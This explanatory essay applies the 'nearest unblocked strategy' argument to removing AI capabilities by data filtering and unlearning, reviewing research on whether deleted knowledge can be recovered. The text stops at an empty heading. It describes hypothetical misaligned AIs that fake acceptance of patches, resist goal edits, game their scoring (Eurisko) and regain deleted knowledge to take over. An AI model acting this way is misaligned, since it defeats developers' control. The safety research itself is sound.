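# Nearest unblocked strategy and the removal of AI capabilities

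## The argument about patched goals

AI alignment is the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the ends their developers intend. When developers forbid a strategy, the nearest unblocked strategy is the most similar one that the prohibition does not cover. An optimizer, which is any system that searches for whatever scores best on some criterion, tends to switch to that strategy when its first choice is forbidden. Does the same thing happen when developers leave the criterion unchanged but delete knowledge that the system would need?

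The original argument was about patching an AI's goal, not deleting its capabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, set it out on Arbital, an online encyclopedia that carried many of his explanations of alignment problems. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a habit that developers might easily fall into. When they see a system doing or planning something bad, they patch its goal by adding a penalty or rule to exclude that one thing.

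### Happiness, heroin and the next patch

Yudkowsky's example starts from an early proposal to align AI by giving it the goal of making humans happy. He assumes that the developers succeed in installing this goal, that they can read the AI's plans before it acts on them, and that the AI does not resist when they edit its goal.

At first the AI organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. This encourages the programmers to give it more computing power. Its strategy space (all the courses of action it can conceive of and carry out) grows until it includes giving people heroin, and the AI starts planning to do so. The programmers notice and add a penalty of 100 units of utility for administering heroin. The AI gets slightly smarter and plans to administer cocaine instead. The programmers then penalize the other prohibited drugs one by one, and the AI starts researching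 a new drug that isn't on any list.

So the programmers penalize a broader category, the AI forcibly administering any psychoactive drug. The AI now plans to build a separate machine to do it. They extend the penalty to machines, and the AI plans to pay humans. They extend it again to all involuntary administration of such drugs, wording it carefully so that the AI does not try to close the better parts of psychiatric hospitals. The AI then plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. After a penalty on persuasion, it goes back to the garbage. Then it becomes too capable for anyone to edit against its will, and its strategy space now includes altering human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates and looking after the twitching bodies.

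The general form is short. Write $U_i$ for the AI's utility function in round $i$, the function that scores outcomes. The AI settles on the best option within its reach, $X_i$, and the humans find it undesirable. They devise a penalty $P_i$ to exclude the bad region around $X_i$ and add it to the old function, so that

$$U_{i+1} = U_i + P_i.$$

The optimum shifts to some $X_i^*$ that seems acceptable. When the strategy space next widens, $U_{i+1}$ has a new optimum $X_{i+1}$, which closely resembles $X_i$, differing only about as much as needed to escape $P_i$. The developers then need $P_{i+1}$, and so on.

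The patch appears to work until the AI thinks of another high-scoring option. Suppose that heroin scores 90 on the happiness criterion, cocaine 88 and jokes 10, and that the AI has not yet thought of cocaine. The penalty lowers heroin's score to −10, so the AI chooses jokes and the developers see a well-behaved system. Once the AI thinks of cocaine, it chooses that instead, because cocaine scores 78 points more than jokes. Good behaviour after a patch is therefore evidence about the options the AI has now, but weak evidence about the options it will have after its next gain in capability. This led Yudkowsky to worry about commercial incentives, since a developer who needs today's system to show no visible problems can achieve that by patching.

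The AI in the story switches to cocaine because the unchanged part of its utility function still rewards whatever made heroin attractive, not because it is attached to heroin or wants to defeat its programmers. In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, explains why the AI is likely to choose a similar behaviour. It was attempting the banned behaviour, so that behaviour probably had a high value by its own criterion, and similar behaviours are likely to have a high value too. This assumes that scores fall off gradually as behaviours become less similar. An optimizer takes the best option left, so if a very different option scores higher than all the similar ones, it will choose that one. The prediction that the AI will choose a similar behaviour usually holds, but it could fail in a particular case without the rest of the argument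 failing.

### When the argument applies

Yudkowsky states three preconditions, and each of them rules something out.

The argument assumes that the system selects actions by their consequences, or at least runs a search in which the criterion that favored the blocked option can also favor a similar one. If a patch blocks an event that leads to the goal, a similar event may still lead there. A system that repeated a fixed list of actions would not look for a substitute.

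The domain also has to be too rich for the developers to describe all the relevant neighbours. In tic-tac-toe, considered as a purely logical game, a developer could forbid the centre square and check the other eight to be certain that none works almost like the centre while escaping the definition of "centre". Nobody can check every way of making people happy. A related entry, *Rich domain*, defines richness relative to human intelligence. A domain is rich to the extent that its search space is too large and irregular for us to search for all the best strategies, and that its known mechanics do not let us easily prove some event or goal to be out of reach. Its scale runs from logical tic-tac-toe through logical chess and Go to the human brain, the Internet and the real world. Real-world tic-tac-toe is somewhere in the middle, because a player of a physical board game can do more than move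 pieces. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists some of the options in real-world chess, including annoying the opponent, bribing the referees and switching pieces while nobody is looking.

The remaining precondition is that the developers have no exact specification of what they value in the domain. Chess does not meet this precondition. Human players cannot reliably identify winning moves, so the game is complicated enough to surprise them, but a programmer can state exactly which final positions count as a win. The program searches for those, so nobody has to write an endless series of patches about what good play looks like. An exact goal helps only if the program searches for it effectively. Yudkowsky gives the example of a very early chess program that is bad at pursuing wins. If it keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board for some strange reason,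 and its programmers forbid the move, it may well throw the queen onto the left edge for the same reason.

The argument depends mostly on this last precondition, which Yudkowsky defends by pointing out that a single word can stand for a very complicated category. "Poisonous" is one word to a human, yet the set of molecules that are safe to eat has a very complicated shape when described in terms of molecular biology. He thinks the same is true of "low-value", so the instruction "do this, only not in some weird low-value way" is less simple than people feel it ought to be, and a system that keeps producing weird low-value versions is not necessarily being perverse. The instruction would work if the AI's concept of "low-value" covered everything of low value. But a developer who could supply that concept would have solved the original problem and would need no patches, and a handful of labelled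 examples is unlikely to specify it.

He also sees the pattern in human behaviour. When a legislature outlaws a profitable practice, firms that expect no penalty for keeping to the letter of the law often adopt a similar one that the law doesn't cover. This is thin evidence, since he cites no cases and concedes that law-abiding humans are poor analogies for algorithms, but it makes the pattern harder to dismiss as an artefact of hypothetical AIs.

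Alignment researchers call a problem patch-resistant if simple fixes tend to make it reappear somewhere else. *Patch resistant* traces most alleged cases either to desired behaviour that is too complex to specify or to bad behaviour that is a convergent instrumental strategy, meaning a step such as avoiding shutdown that serves almost any goal. The happiness story depends mainly on complexity. Instrumental reasoning enters at the end, when the AI stops letting anyone edit its goal, and this leads to disaster instead of another round of corrections. Yudkowsky allows that the users might survive if the AI kept checking new plans with them indefinitely and never hid anything from them. He would not rely on that, and would rather confine an AI to approved kinds of strategy than allow every conceivable strategy except those ruled out as bad.

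### Learning the rule behind the patches

Armstrong's own example is a cleaning robot that rushes through its job and knocks over a white vase. Its owners add a patch, "don't break any white vases", and on the next run it breaks a blue one. They add a patch for blue vases, then red, then mauve-turquoise, then black vases with cloisonné enamel.

Armstrong proposes treating the patches as data. The robot should infer from what they have in common that it shouldn't break vases, instead of obeying each one literally. He notes that even a single patch requires some learning of this kind, because the robot has to recognize a white vase in any location and any light. In the ambitious version, the AI gets a mixed list of prohibitions (don't break vases, don't vacuum the cat, don't use bleach on paintings, don't obey orders from a drunk human), and the hope is that it will derive restrictions nobody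 wrote down, such as a ban on imprisoning small children. Armstrong leaves open whether any set of examples would be deep enough for that. He also recognizes that the AI could learn from all this correction to manipulate the human correcting it.

One commenter under the post argued that neural networks trained by gradient descent tend to find simple functions that fit their data, so they would learn "don't break vases" more readily than a rule about white ones. Another accepted this for vases but pointed out that the simplest rule can also be the wrong one. If humans give reward by pressing a button, "reward comes from the button" may be the simplest hypothesis that fits, and an AI that adopts it has a reason to seize the button. A third thought the patches were unrealistically narrow, because a child whose grandfather shouts at him for breaking a white vase does not conclude that he may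 break blue ones. Armstrong evidently wrote a later comment calling the post an old one that he no longer really agrees with.

If the remedy worked, developers would not need to write an exact specification, because the AI would supply one. But the rule the AI inferred would have to become part of the criterion it uses to select its actions, and an accurate idea of what its developers dislike does not ensure this. The happiness AI might understand perfectly well that its programmers object to cocaine and still not take that objection into account when it selects its actions.

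### Eurisko and the changing rules

Both examples so far are imaginary. A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* offered a real one, the program Eurisko, which the commenter said had several times found a nearby unblocked strategy after people had patched against it. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote Eurisko to discover new concepts and heuristics (rules of thumb). In 1981 he used it to design a fleet for a national tournament of Traveller, a futuristic naval wargame with a budget of a trillion credits and well over a hundred pages of rules. Lenat's own account partly supports the commenter.

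Most entrants brought about 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons, and it won easily. According to Lenat's *EURISKO*, the fleet also included a tiny, agile, unarmed ship that no normal enemy could hit. If a battle went badly, that ship could hold the front line alone while the others withdrew, repaired themselves and started again. The tournament directors changed the rules for 1982 to prevent such designs. For instance, they banned repairs, which made the unhittable ship almost useless.

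In the case the commenter quoted, the rules required each fleet to keep a minimum share of its tonnage away from the fighting, in ships that served as fuel tenders. Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, explains that one of Eurisko's heuristics suggested using warships as the tenders, so that moderately damaged ships at the front could trade places with fresh ones from the rear. The directors responded by slowing the exchange. According to Lenat, the rule changes opened more loopholes than they closed. In one of the new loopholes, a damaged ship fired on itself and sank so that it would not reduce the fleet's agility. This does look like a near neighbour of the first trick, since both get a damaged ship out of the line before it becomes a burden.

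The fleet as a whole changed from mostly slow, heavily armoured ships in 1981 to mostly very fast ships with no armour in 1982. Eurisko still avoided large weapons, even though the new rules made them much cheaper. The general heuristics carried over better than the designs. One of them advised choosing a solution that is nearly, but not quite, extreme, and in 1982 it quickly led to a ship with practically no defence, which had a key role in the final fleet. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, quotes Lenat as saying that the directors announced the final rules only a week or so before the tournament, and that this would not have been enough time in the first year. Eurisko won again, and the organizers asked Lenat not to come back.

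There are two reasons to be careful about using this as evidence for the argument about patches. First, a human was involved throughout. Lenat reviewed the results about every 12 hours of machine time, removed heuristics he thought invalid, and credited the first win 60 per cent to himself and 40 per cent to Eurisko. Second, the directors removed options from the game, but nobody patched Eurisko's goal, which in both years was to win. The tournament does show that after the directors removed Eurisko's best strategies, its search found others that its opponents had not foreseen, some similar to the old ones and some very different.

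A smaller episode in Lenat's paper fits Yudkowsky's argument more closely. Eurisko scored each of its heuristics for usefulness, and one new heuristic soon scored close to the maximum of 1000. It turned out that all it did was add its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a highly rated conjecture appeared. Here the criterion itself was faulty, and Lenat found this type of trick particularly difficult to prevent.

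### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky in the comments on the Arbital page. He accepted the basic reasoning but saw it as a reductio of one approach, building an AI that pursues an explicit, directly defined goal. He thought any design with this problem would probably be unworkable for many other reasons too. He doubted that anyone would ever build a system to maximize some quantity while ruling out bad solutions with improvised penalties, because such a design looks doomed from the start. In his view, if you want something you cannot define explicitly, you have to build a system that does not maximize an explicit definition. He expected reasonable people to see this and work on designs that work, or that fail for subtler reasons, and he was not sure that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about anything.

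Yudkowsky tried to find the disagreement by asking whether the advanced agents that matter will be consequentialists, or will maximize anything over a rich space. He expected that they would. He thought Christiano's answer was no because of "approval agents", a design in which the AI takes the actions its overseer would rate most highly instead of pursuing an outcome of its own. Yudkowsky expected that approval agents would also turn out to maximize something once somebody worked out their architecture in more detail. He then said he would make the article say explicitly that the problem comes from consequentialism or bounded maximizing in a rich domain where nobody can write the values down accurately.

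Christiano was right about practice, at least in that the developers of today's language models do not write utility functions by hand. But a trained system might still search over consequences even if nobody wrote down a goal for it, so Yudkowsky's question remains open. The dispute matters less for the question about deletion than it first seems. That question concerns a misaligned AI, one that pursues ends its developers did not intend and would reject, and anyone who takes that worry seriously already accepts that the system chooses its actions to achieve some end.

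### From patches to missing knowledge

The Arbital page also links to what it calls an epistemic version of the argument, in a comment on Armstrong's post *JFK was not assassinated*. The post imagines an agent that assigns a probability of zero to the assassination of President Kennedy. At first the agent behaves very strangely and sees a vast conspiracy to fake the evidence. But the conspiracy never makes a mistake, so the agent learns to expect more evidence of the same sort. After a thorough investigation, it may conclude that an undetectable miracle killed the president just as Oswald fired and missed. By then its predictions about the future are almost the same as everyone else's. The agent has adopted the closest belief still available, much as the AI in the happiness example takes the closest action that isn't blocked. Unlike an AI that has never seen the evidence, though, this agent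 keeps all of its evidence and can reason its way around the blocked belief.

Capability removal is an attempt to put an AI in that position by taking away the knowledge it would need to do something. In data filtering, developers leave documents or passages on a topic, such as the biology of dangerous viruses, out of the training data so that the model never learns it. In unlearning, they start with a model that has already learned the topic and change its weights, the numerical parameters that store what it has learned, aiming to remove that knowledge while keeping the rest. Neither method sets out to change any goals the model has. In refusal training, developers train the model to decline certain requests, but a model that declines to explain how to culture a virus may still know how. Refusal training resembles a patch because it changes what the model is disposed to do and leaves its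 knowledge in place.

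## What changes when knowledge is deleted instead

The system picks the strategy in its strategy space $S$ that has the highest value under its utility function $U$. A patch replaces $U$ with $U + P$ without changing $S$. Deleting knowledge instead removes some strategies from $S$, and the system ranks those that remain by the same $U$.

In the happiness example, the patched AI told jokes until it thought of cocaine. If the developers instead delete the AI's knowledge of pharmacology, it no longer knows of either drug, so it tells jokes and again appears well-behaved. But heroin would still have its original high score if the AI ever learned of it. If both AIs were given a pharmacology textbook, the patched one would switch to cocaine and the other would switch to heroin.

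Shrinking $S$ leaves every action physically possible but removes the AI's ability to pick some of them out. A language model that has lost its virology can still print any sequence of words, including a correct laboratory protocol, but it no longer knows which sequence that is. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010), a paper on decision-makers who don't know all the actions open to them, draws a similar line between potential actions and useful ones. Someone looking for a proof, for example, is in principle searching through all possible English texts, nearly all of them useless. Such a person may also know that an action would be valuable without knowing what it is, as with a proof of the conjecture that $P \neq NP$. So a deletion could leave an AI that never thinks of bioweapons and therefore has nothing to look for, or one that knows they exist and wants one but has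 no idea how to make it.

### Checking the preconditions

Yudkowsky's argument assumes an AI that searches for actions whose consequences fit its criterion, and deleting knowledge does not stop that search. A system that doesn't search behaves quite differently. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on web text after filtering out medical words and phrases. When they asked the largest models about health, the models mostly gave fluent falsehoods or irrelevant answers instead of looking for another way to help, and one got stuck repeating the word "bacteria". These were small models answering single questions, so the results tell us little about a capable agent pursuing a goal.

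The argument also depends on the domain being too rich for developers to describe all the relevant neighbours. To write a patch, developers have to describe the neighbours of a bad strategy, and to delete knowledge, they have to think of everything from which the system could work that knowledge out, as well as every other route to the same end. In the real world neither list will be complete. Within the deleted subject, though, deletion can do better than a patch, because the system can lose its knowledge of a virus the developers never thought of, provided that knowledge is removed with the rest of virology.

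The remaining precondition, that nobody can specify exactly what the developers value, matters less for deletion. The developers have to specify a subject instead, and it is much easier to teach a classifier to recognize "medicine" than "low-value". Rathi and Radford's best classifier for medical words scored 0.89 on a measure where 1 is perfect, even though its training labels were noisy.

But an AI will look for a substitute even if its goal is exactly what its developers intended, as Eurisko did when the tournament rules changed. Searching a rich domain is enough to produce a substitute, and a flawed goal makes that substitute harmful. Anyone worried about a misaligned AI already assumes that its goal is flawed. Unlike Eurisko, which could not bring back a tactic that the rules had banned, an AI may be able to relearn what its developers deleted.

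### How far away the substitute lies

A patch leaves similar strategies usable, so the AI's substitute is usually close to the original. Deleting a whole subject can remove the similar strategies too, since they depend on the same knowledge. For example, an AI that has lost all its knowledge of virology, rather than its knowledge of one virus, can't simply switch to another virus and has to find a strategy that doesn't require virology.

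There is some evidence that unlearning does remove neighbouring knowledge. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) studied models after unlearning by four methods. They wrote harmless questions using keywords from the material the models were supposed to forget. If the material explained how to mix two substances into a bomb, for instance, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. In one result, answers to 75.2 per cent of these questions received the lowest possible score, 1 out of 10, although the original model could answer them. They also trained a second model to find further failures, and the corresponding figure was 98.7 per cent, but they had selected those questions because the unlearned model did badly on them. That figure shows how far from the target failures can occur, but is weak evidence of how common they are.

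Ko and colleagues regard all this as damage, and for users it is. It also shows that an unlearning method can remove things its developers never listed. But it doesn't prove that the dangerous neighbours were removed too, because a model that prints gibberish may still have the knowledge in its weights. Filtering gave a cleaner result. Rathi and Radford's largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. Those filtered at the word level did slightly worse in biology, and no worse in other sciences or in subjects outside science.

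A deletion can also be as narrow as a patch. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) points out that a model can often recover a fact it no longer recalls directly by reasoning from related facts, and proposes removing enough of those to block every such inference. In *Epistemic exclusion*, Yudkowsky (2015) asks how to build a really good mathematician that never knows or cares whether 333 is prime. It might have to ignore casting out nines, a check based on adding up a number's digits, whenever it saw 333. He also asks what would happen if someone told it to multiply 3 by 100 + 10 + 1, which equals 333. Deletion therefore pushes the substitute farther away mainly when it removes a whole subject, which is also when it removes the most useful knowledge.

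A distant substitute is probably worse for the AI, which ranked it lower than the original strategy, but developers may be less ready for it. A developer who patches against heroin can rightly expect the AI to try other drugs next. If developers instead delete the AI's knowledge of virology, its next strategy may share nothing with the old one except the goal.

### The motive that remains

A system that has accepted a patch no longer pursues the forbidden outcome. With heroin penalized, the happiness AI would not use heroin even if it were available. It may look for something similar, but because its current goal gives heroin a bad score, it has no reason to undo the patch and some reason to protect it. Deleting knowledge leaves a system's goal unchanged, so if the knowledge would help achieve that goal, the system has a reason to get it back.

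Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* defines three useful terms. Directing an AI means getting it to want the right thing in some domain. Limiting it means getting it not to think or act in domains where it isn't aligned. A limited AI that got an Internet connection would do nothing with it, because its programmers had not approved that domain. Opposing an AI means assuming it would act wrongly if it could and trying to stop it from succeeding, for example by keeping it offline inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

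A patch is an attempt to direct the AI. Deleting knowledge from a misaligned AI is a form of opposition, because the bad search still runs and the developers hope that it finds nothing. Deletion resembles limiting in that the AI ends up not thinking about viruses, but it provides only ignorance, whereas a limited AI is also content to stay out of the domain. Yudkowsky's epistemic exclusion likewise requires an AI that doesn't model some part of reality and, if it would keep its design when modifying itself, doesn't want to model it.

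Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* accepts such measures only as a fallback. If a plan depends on the AI searching for a strategy and finding none, the search may cover some class of strategies that nobody imagined, and the developers could hardly ever be confident of having ruled everything out. The entry compares fallbacks to the containment shell of a nuclear power plant, which engineers build even though they don't expect the core to melt down. This is a good argument against relying on deletion alone, but a much weaker one against combining deletion with other measures, and the entry recommends adding fallbacks once the main design no longer needs them.

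An AI might also want its knowledge back for innocent reasons. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* imagines an AI that finds it "regrettably necessary" to reverse an imposed ignorance in order to do its job. The post concludes that such exclusions are probably "metastable", meaning that they last until something disturbs them enough. It acknowledges that this conclusion rests on a single speculative scenario. Still, an assistant with a search engine will often look up an answer it doesn't know, without any bad intentions.

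So far the comparison favours the patch, but only because it assumes that the AI accepts the patch. A misaligned AI that only pretends to accept a new rule keeps its old goals and still knows how to achieve them. Deletion doesn't depend on the AI's agreement. The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger argues along these lines in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024) that removing certain knowledge would make it harder for a badly misaligned AI to take over even if it tried. With data filtering, the AI never acquires the knowledge, so it can't resist losing it.

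### Whether the model notices the gap

A system that doesn't know something is missing will not look for it. Halpern and colleagues model this with an agent that starts out aware of only some of its actions and can choose a special "explore" action that may reveal another. The agent ignores the missing actions unless it suspects they exist. If it does, it will explore, and how well this works depends on $D(j, t)$, the probability that the $t$-th attempt reveals something new when $j$ actions remain undiscovered and the earlier attempts have failed.

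If that probability is too low, the agent may never learn to act near-optimally, even if it knows that exactly one action is missing and what reward it would bring. If the probability is a little higher, the agent can learn, but the time needed may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. If it is high enough, the agent can learn in polynomial time. The search can succeed even in fairly large artificial problems. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019) describes an agent that discovered parts of the problem it had been unaware of and converged on an optimal policy among about a million possible states. So an AI that notices a gap has a reason to search, but it may find nothing.

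Roger and a commenter under his post discussed whether a language model would detect that knowledge was missing. Roger and Aghyad Deeb had proposed testing whether unlearning really removes knowledge by retraining the model on some of the deleted facts and checking whether it improved on other, unrelated ones. The commenter wondered whether this test was too strict. Even if a magical scalpel removed everything about Harry Potter, it might leave a hole of exactly that shape, and after a little training on Harry Potter the rest could fit into place again. Perhaps developers would need to fill the hole with synthetic data.

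Roger was not sure that the test was too strict. If a little training can restore the deleted knowledge, he asked, how confident can anyone be that a misaligned model won't detect the gap and use it to answer questions about Harry Potter when doing so serves its goals? He thought this depended on the deletion method. If the method replaced every fact with its opposite, for example, the model could easily detect the change and reverse the answers.

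He had more hope for mixing in false facts that a model can't tell from true ones. Even if the model knew that its developers had tampered with its knowledge, it might gain little from that. If 90 per cent of the software vulnerabilities it remembered were fake, it would still have to guess which ones were real, and trying a fake one would probably get it caught. However, the simplest version failed when he and Deeb tried it.

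Experiments suggest that a filtered model's internal activity reflects where its knowledge stops. Rathi and Radford trained a simple classifier to tell medical from non-medical words using only a model's internal activity. It worked almost as well on filtered models as on an unfiltered one, and the difference shrank as the models got larger. The classifier did worse on the filtered models when it had to tell neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford think the models were separating the kind of text they had trained on from the kind they had not, which would indicate where the missing knowledge begins but not what it contains.

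Models could also be deliberately trained to use this signal. After the models were trained to decline health questions, the one with medical words removed from its training text declined them twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. The experiment does not show a model using the signal on its own to work out what it lacks.

Unlearning can leave more obvious signs. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025) could tell unlearned models from the originals with over 90 per cent accuracy, even from answers or internal activity on unrelated questions. One of their unlearned models answered a question about a plague attack with a string of disconnected words, including "Answer" several times. But their classifiers were trained on examples from both versions, and a deployed model normally has no copy of the original to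 compare itself with. It could still notice that its output was gibberish and infer that something was wrong.

Models are only moderately good at judging what they know. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that they can learn to identify the limits of their knowledge "to at least some extent". In one of those studies, the mechanism that detected whether a model knew an entity appeared to be separate from those that retrieved facts about it. Deletion might therefore remove the facts but leave the model able to recognize that it doesn't know them, or it might damage that ability too. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) gives examples of this ability failing without any deletion. A model correctly named lignite as a brown, fibrous coal, but claimed not to know when the same question began with "Do you know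 the answer?" On another question, it first said it didn't know, then gave a detailed wrong answer under the other wording.

The AI may also use what it learns about the rest of the world to infer what was removed. Arbital raises this problem for an AI that isn't supposed to think about its own shutdown button. The best explanation of what the AI observes includes a shutdown button, so a general search for good explanations tends to reintroduce one. Yudkowsky similarly expects that an AI built to predict everything except the contents of your basement would develop something that worked like a model of the basement without technically being one. An AI without virology would still read about hospitals, vaccines and quarantines. A commenter on *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, where one of the researchers behind a large filtering experiment summarized its results, calls such leftovers "shadows" of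 the removed knowledge, such as fiction and news articles that mention bombs.

A capable AI would therefore probably work out that it was missing something. Current models often carry on anyway, like the filtered model that told a user that dry lips could be a symptom of cancer. For a developer worried about misalignment, an AI that carried on would be one of the better outcomes, because if it acted on virology it had made up, it would probably fail and might expose itself in the attempt.

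### An illustration with numbers

A simple model with made-up numbers shows how these differences combine. Suppose a misaligned AI has a single goal and picks the route most likely to achieve it. Its best route needs the deleted knowledge and would have succeeded with probability $s_1$. The best route that doesn't need that knowledge succeeds with probability $s_2 \le s_1$. Regaining the knowledge lowers the AI's probability of success by $r$, because it takes time, may not work and may attract attention.

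After the deletion, the AI can take the other route or regain the knowledge and take the original one. It chooses whichever is better, so its chance of success is

$$\max(s_2,\; s_1 - r).$$

Subtracting this from $s_1$ gives the AI's loss,

$$\min(s_1 - s_2,\; r).$$

In the table, $s_1$ is 0.6 throughout.

| Best other route ($s_2$) | Cost of regaining the knowledge ($r$) | What the AI does | Chance of success | Loss |
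|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | Takes the other route | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | Regains the knowledge | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | Takes the other route | 0.2 | 0.4 |

When the other route is nearly as good, even thorough deletion achieves little. Raising $r$ from 0.25 to 0.5 would make no difference in the top row, because the AI wouldn't regain the knowledge even at 0.25. When the other route is poor, the same increase raises the loss from 0.25 to 0.4. Raising $r$ past 0.4 has no further effect, because the AI then takes the other route instead of regaining the knowledge.

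If a patch rules out the AI's best route, which has a 0.60 chance of success, but leaves a close variant with a 0.58 chance, the AI's chance of success falls by 0.02. Deleting knowledge would lower it by no more than that if the deletion were so narrow that the AI could still use the variant. If the AI only pretends to accept the patch, it keeps its original route and may lose nothing.

The measured difficulty of regaining knowledge varies a great deal. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), a model trained without code in the programming language Rust regained most of the missing skill once the data returned. O'Brien, however, reports that models trained on data filtered to remove dangerous biology still performed well below the unfiltered model after further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the removed kind of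 material. Neither result directly gives a value of $r$, which also depends on whether an AI could get the data and train on it without anyone noticing.

Several of the model's assumptions may not hold. It treats every success as equally bad and assumes the AI tries only one route, when a real AI might try several at once. It also takes $s_2$ as fixed, but if both routes depend on the deleted subject, the deletion could spoil the other route too and make the loss larger. Finally, it assumes the AI knows all three numbers, and so knows that it has a gap. An AI that had lost all thought of the original route would take the other one and lose $s_1 - s_2$, however easily it could have regained the knowledge. An AI that mistook invented virology for the real thing and set out on the original route might have almost no chance of success, and would then lose nearly the whole 0.6.

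## Getting the deleted knowledge back

The effort needed to regain deleted knowledge, $r$ in the model above, depends on what the deletion did to the AI's weights. If the knowledge is still there and the AI has merely stopped using it, a handful of training examples may bring it back. If the knowledge is gone, somebody has to supply it again, as training data or as documents for the AI to read while it works. Both are forms of recovery, because the information already exists somewhere and the AI doesn't need to work it out by reasoning.

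Most of the measurements concern an outside attacker who has a copy of the weights and can retrain them at will. A misaligned model in a developer's data centre usually can't retrain itself, but it may be able to read about what was deleted, and its developers will probably keep training it.

### A test with held-out facts

To test whether unlearning removed facts or only hid them, researchers have often retrained the model on the deleted material and measured how quickly it improved. But nobody knows how quickly a model without the facts would have improved.

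Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this problem with the retraining test mentioned earlier. They use a set of facts so unrelated that knowing all but one gives no real help with the last. They unlearn the whole set, retrain the model on four fifths of it, and ask about the remaining fifth. The retraining can't have taught the model those held-out facts, so if it now gets them right, they were still in the weights after unlearning.

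A toy model shows why this works. Suppose a model's tendency to answer question $i$ correctly is $g k_i$, where $k_i$ is how firmly it has stored the fact and $g$ is a gate that controls whether it uses its stored facts about the topic. Unlearning that only hides the facts pushes $g$ towards zero. Retraining on some of them pushes $g$ up again, and the others reappear because every $k_i$ is intact. Unlearning that removes the facts sets every $k_i$ to zero, so retraining rebuilds only the facts it covers. Real networks need not have a single gate, but the test relies on the hidden facts sharing some similar mechanism.

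Deeb and Roger also give an exact definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been 1949, and developers had trained a model in that world and then unlearned the date. If the unlearning had fully worked, the resulting weights would not differ in any predictable way from those in our world. Write $\theta$ for the weights after training, $Y$ for the correct answer and $U$ for the unlearning process. Removal is complete when

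$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

They ran most of their experiments on the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. Three of their four datasets tested facts the model had learned in its original training, or pretraining. One covered the years of twentieth-century events. Another came from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects, which they divided so that the retraining and the final test never shared a subject area. The third came from WMDP, a benchmark of questions about knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers, from which they removed overlapping questions. For the fourth, they made up random names and birth years and taught them to the model before making it forget them. Each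 experiment used 628 facts for retraining and 157 for the final test.

They tried three unlearning methods. Gradient difference trains the model to do worse on the unwanted facts and still do well on others. RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, disturbs the model's internal activity when a hazardous topic comes up and is meant to leave it unchanged otherwise. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. In the main comparison, they counted only unlearning that reduced the model's accuracy on material it was supposed to keep by no more than 5 per cent.

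For facts from pretraining, the unlearned models, once retrained, reached at least 88 per cent of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. This ratio slightly overstates recovery, because guessing among four options scores 25 per cent. If the original scored 60 per cent and the unlearned model 53, the ratio would be 88 per cent, but the unlearned model would have regained 28 of the 35 points above guessing, or 80 per cent. Most of the knowledge had still survived. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on the material to be kept fell to 25 per cent, retraining brought back much of the knowledge that RMU was meant to remove.

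They also checked that the test could detect knowledge they knew was hidden in a model. They taught the model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned the birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35 per cent, and retraining quickly raised it to 83 per cent.

The test can still miss knowledge that remains in the model. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not expose the rest. A comment under *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* describes a worse case, a model that can produce the dangerous material only when the prompt contains a password. If the method also made the model hard to retrain, the model would pass the test despite keeping the knowledge. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, because nobody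 can divide a skill into parts where learning one doesn't help with the others.

### The corrected result on birthdays

In the first version of the paper, retraining also recovered the random birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, the researchers found that some names appeared more than once with different birthdays. When they fixed the dataset and repeated the experiments, retraining recovered less than 35 per cent of the original accuracy after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, but still recovered most of it after RMU. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2 per cent after the same retraining, so gradient difference and training on wrong answers had left very little of the knowledge in the model.

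The correction shows that unlearning can remove facts from weights, at least when a model has only recently learned them. It also casts doubt on other studies that test unlearning by teaching a model invented facts and then deleting them. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset) makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. Random birthdays may also be easier to remove because they are unconnected to anything else the model knows, though the exact years of historical events are nearly as isolated, and those came back. Roger notes that he and Deeb have seen the problem in only one dataset. For a developer worried about virology, the results on facts learned in pretraining matter more, because that is when a model would have learned virology.

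### Unlearning that works like refusal

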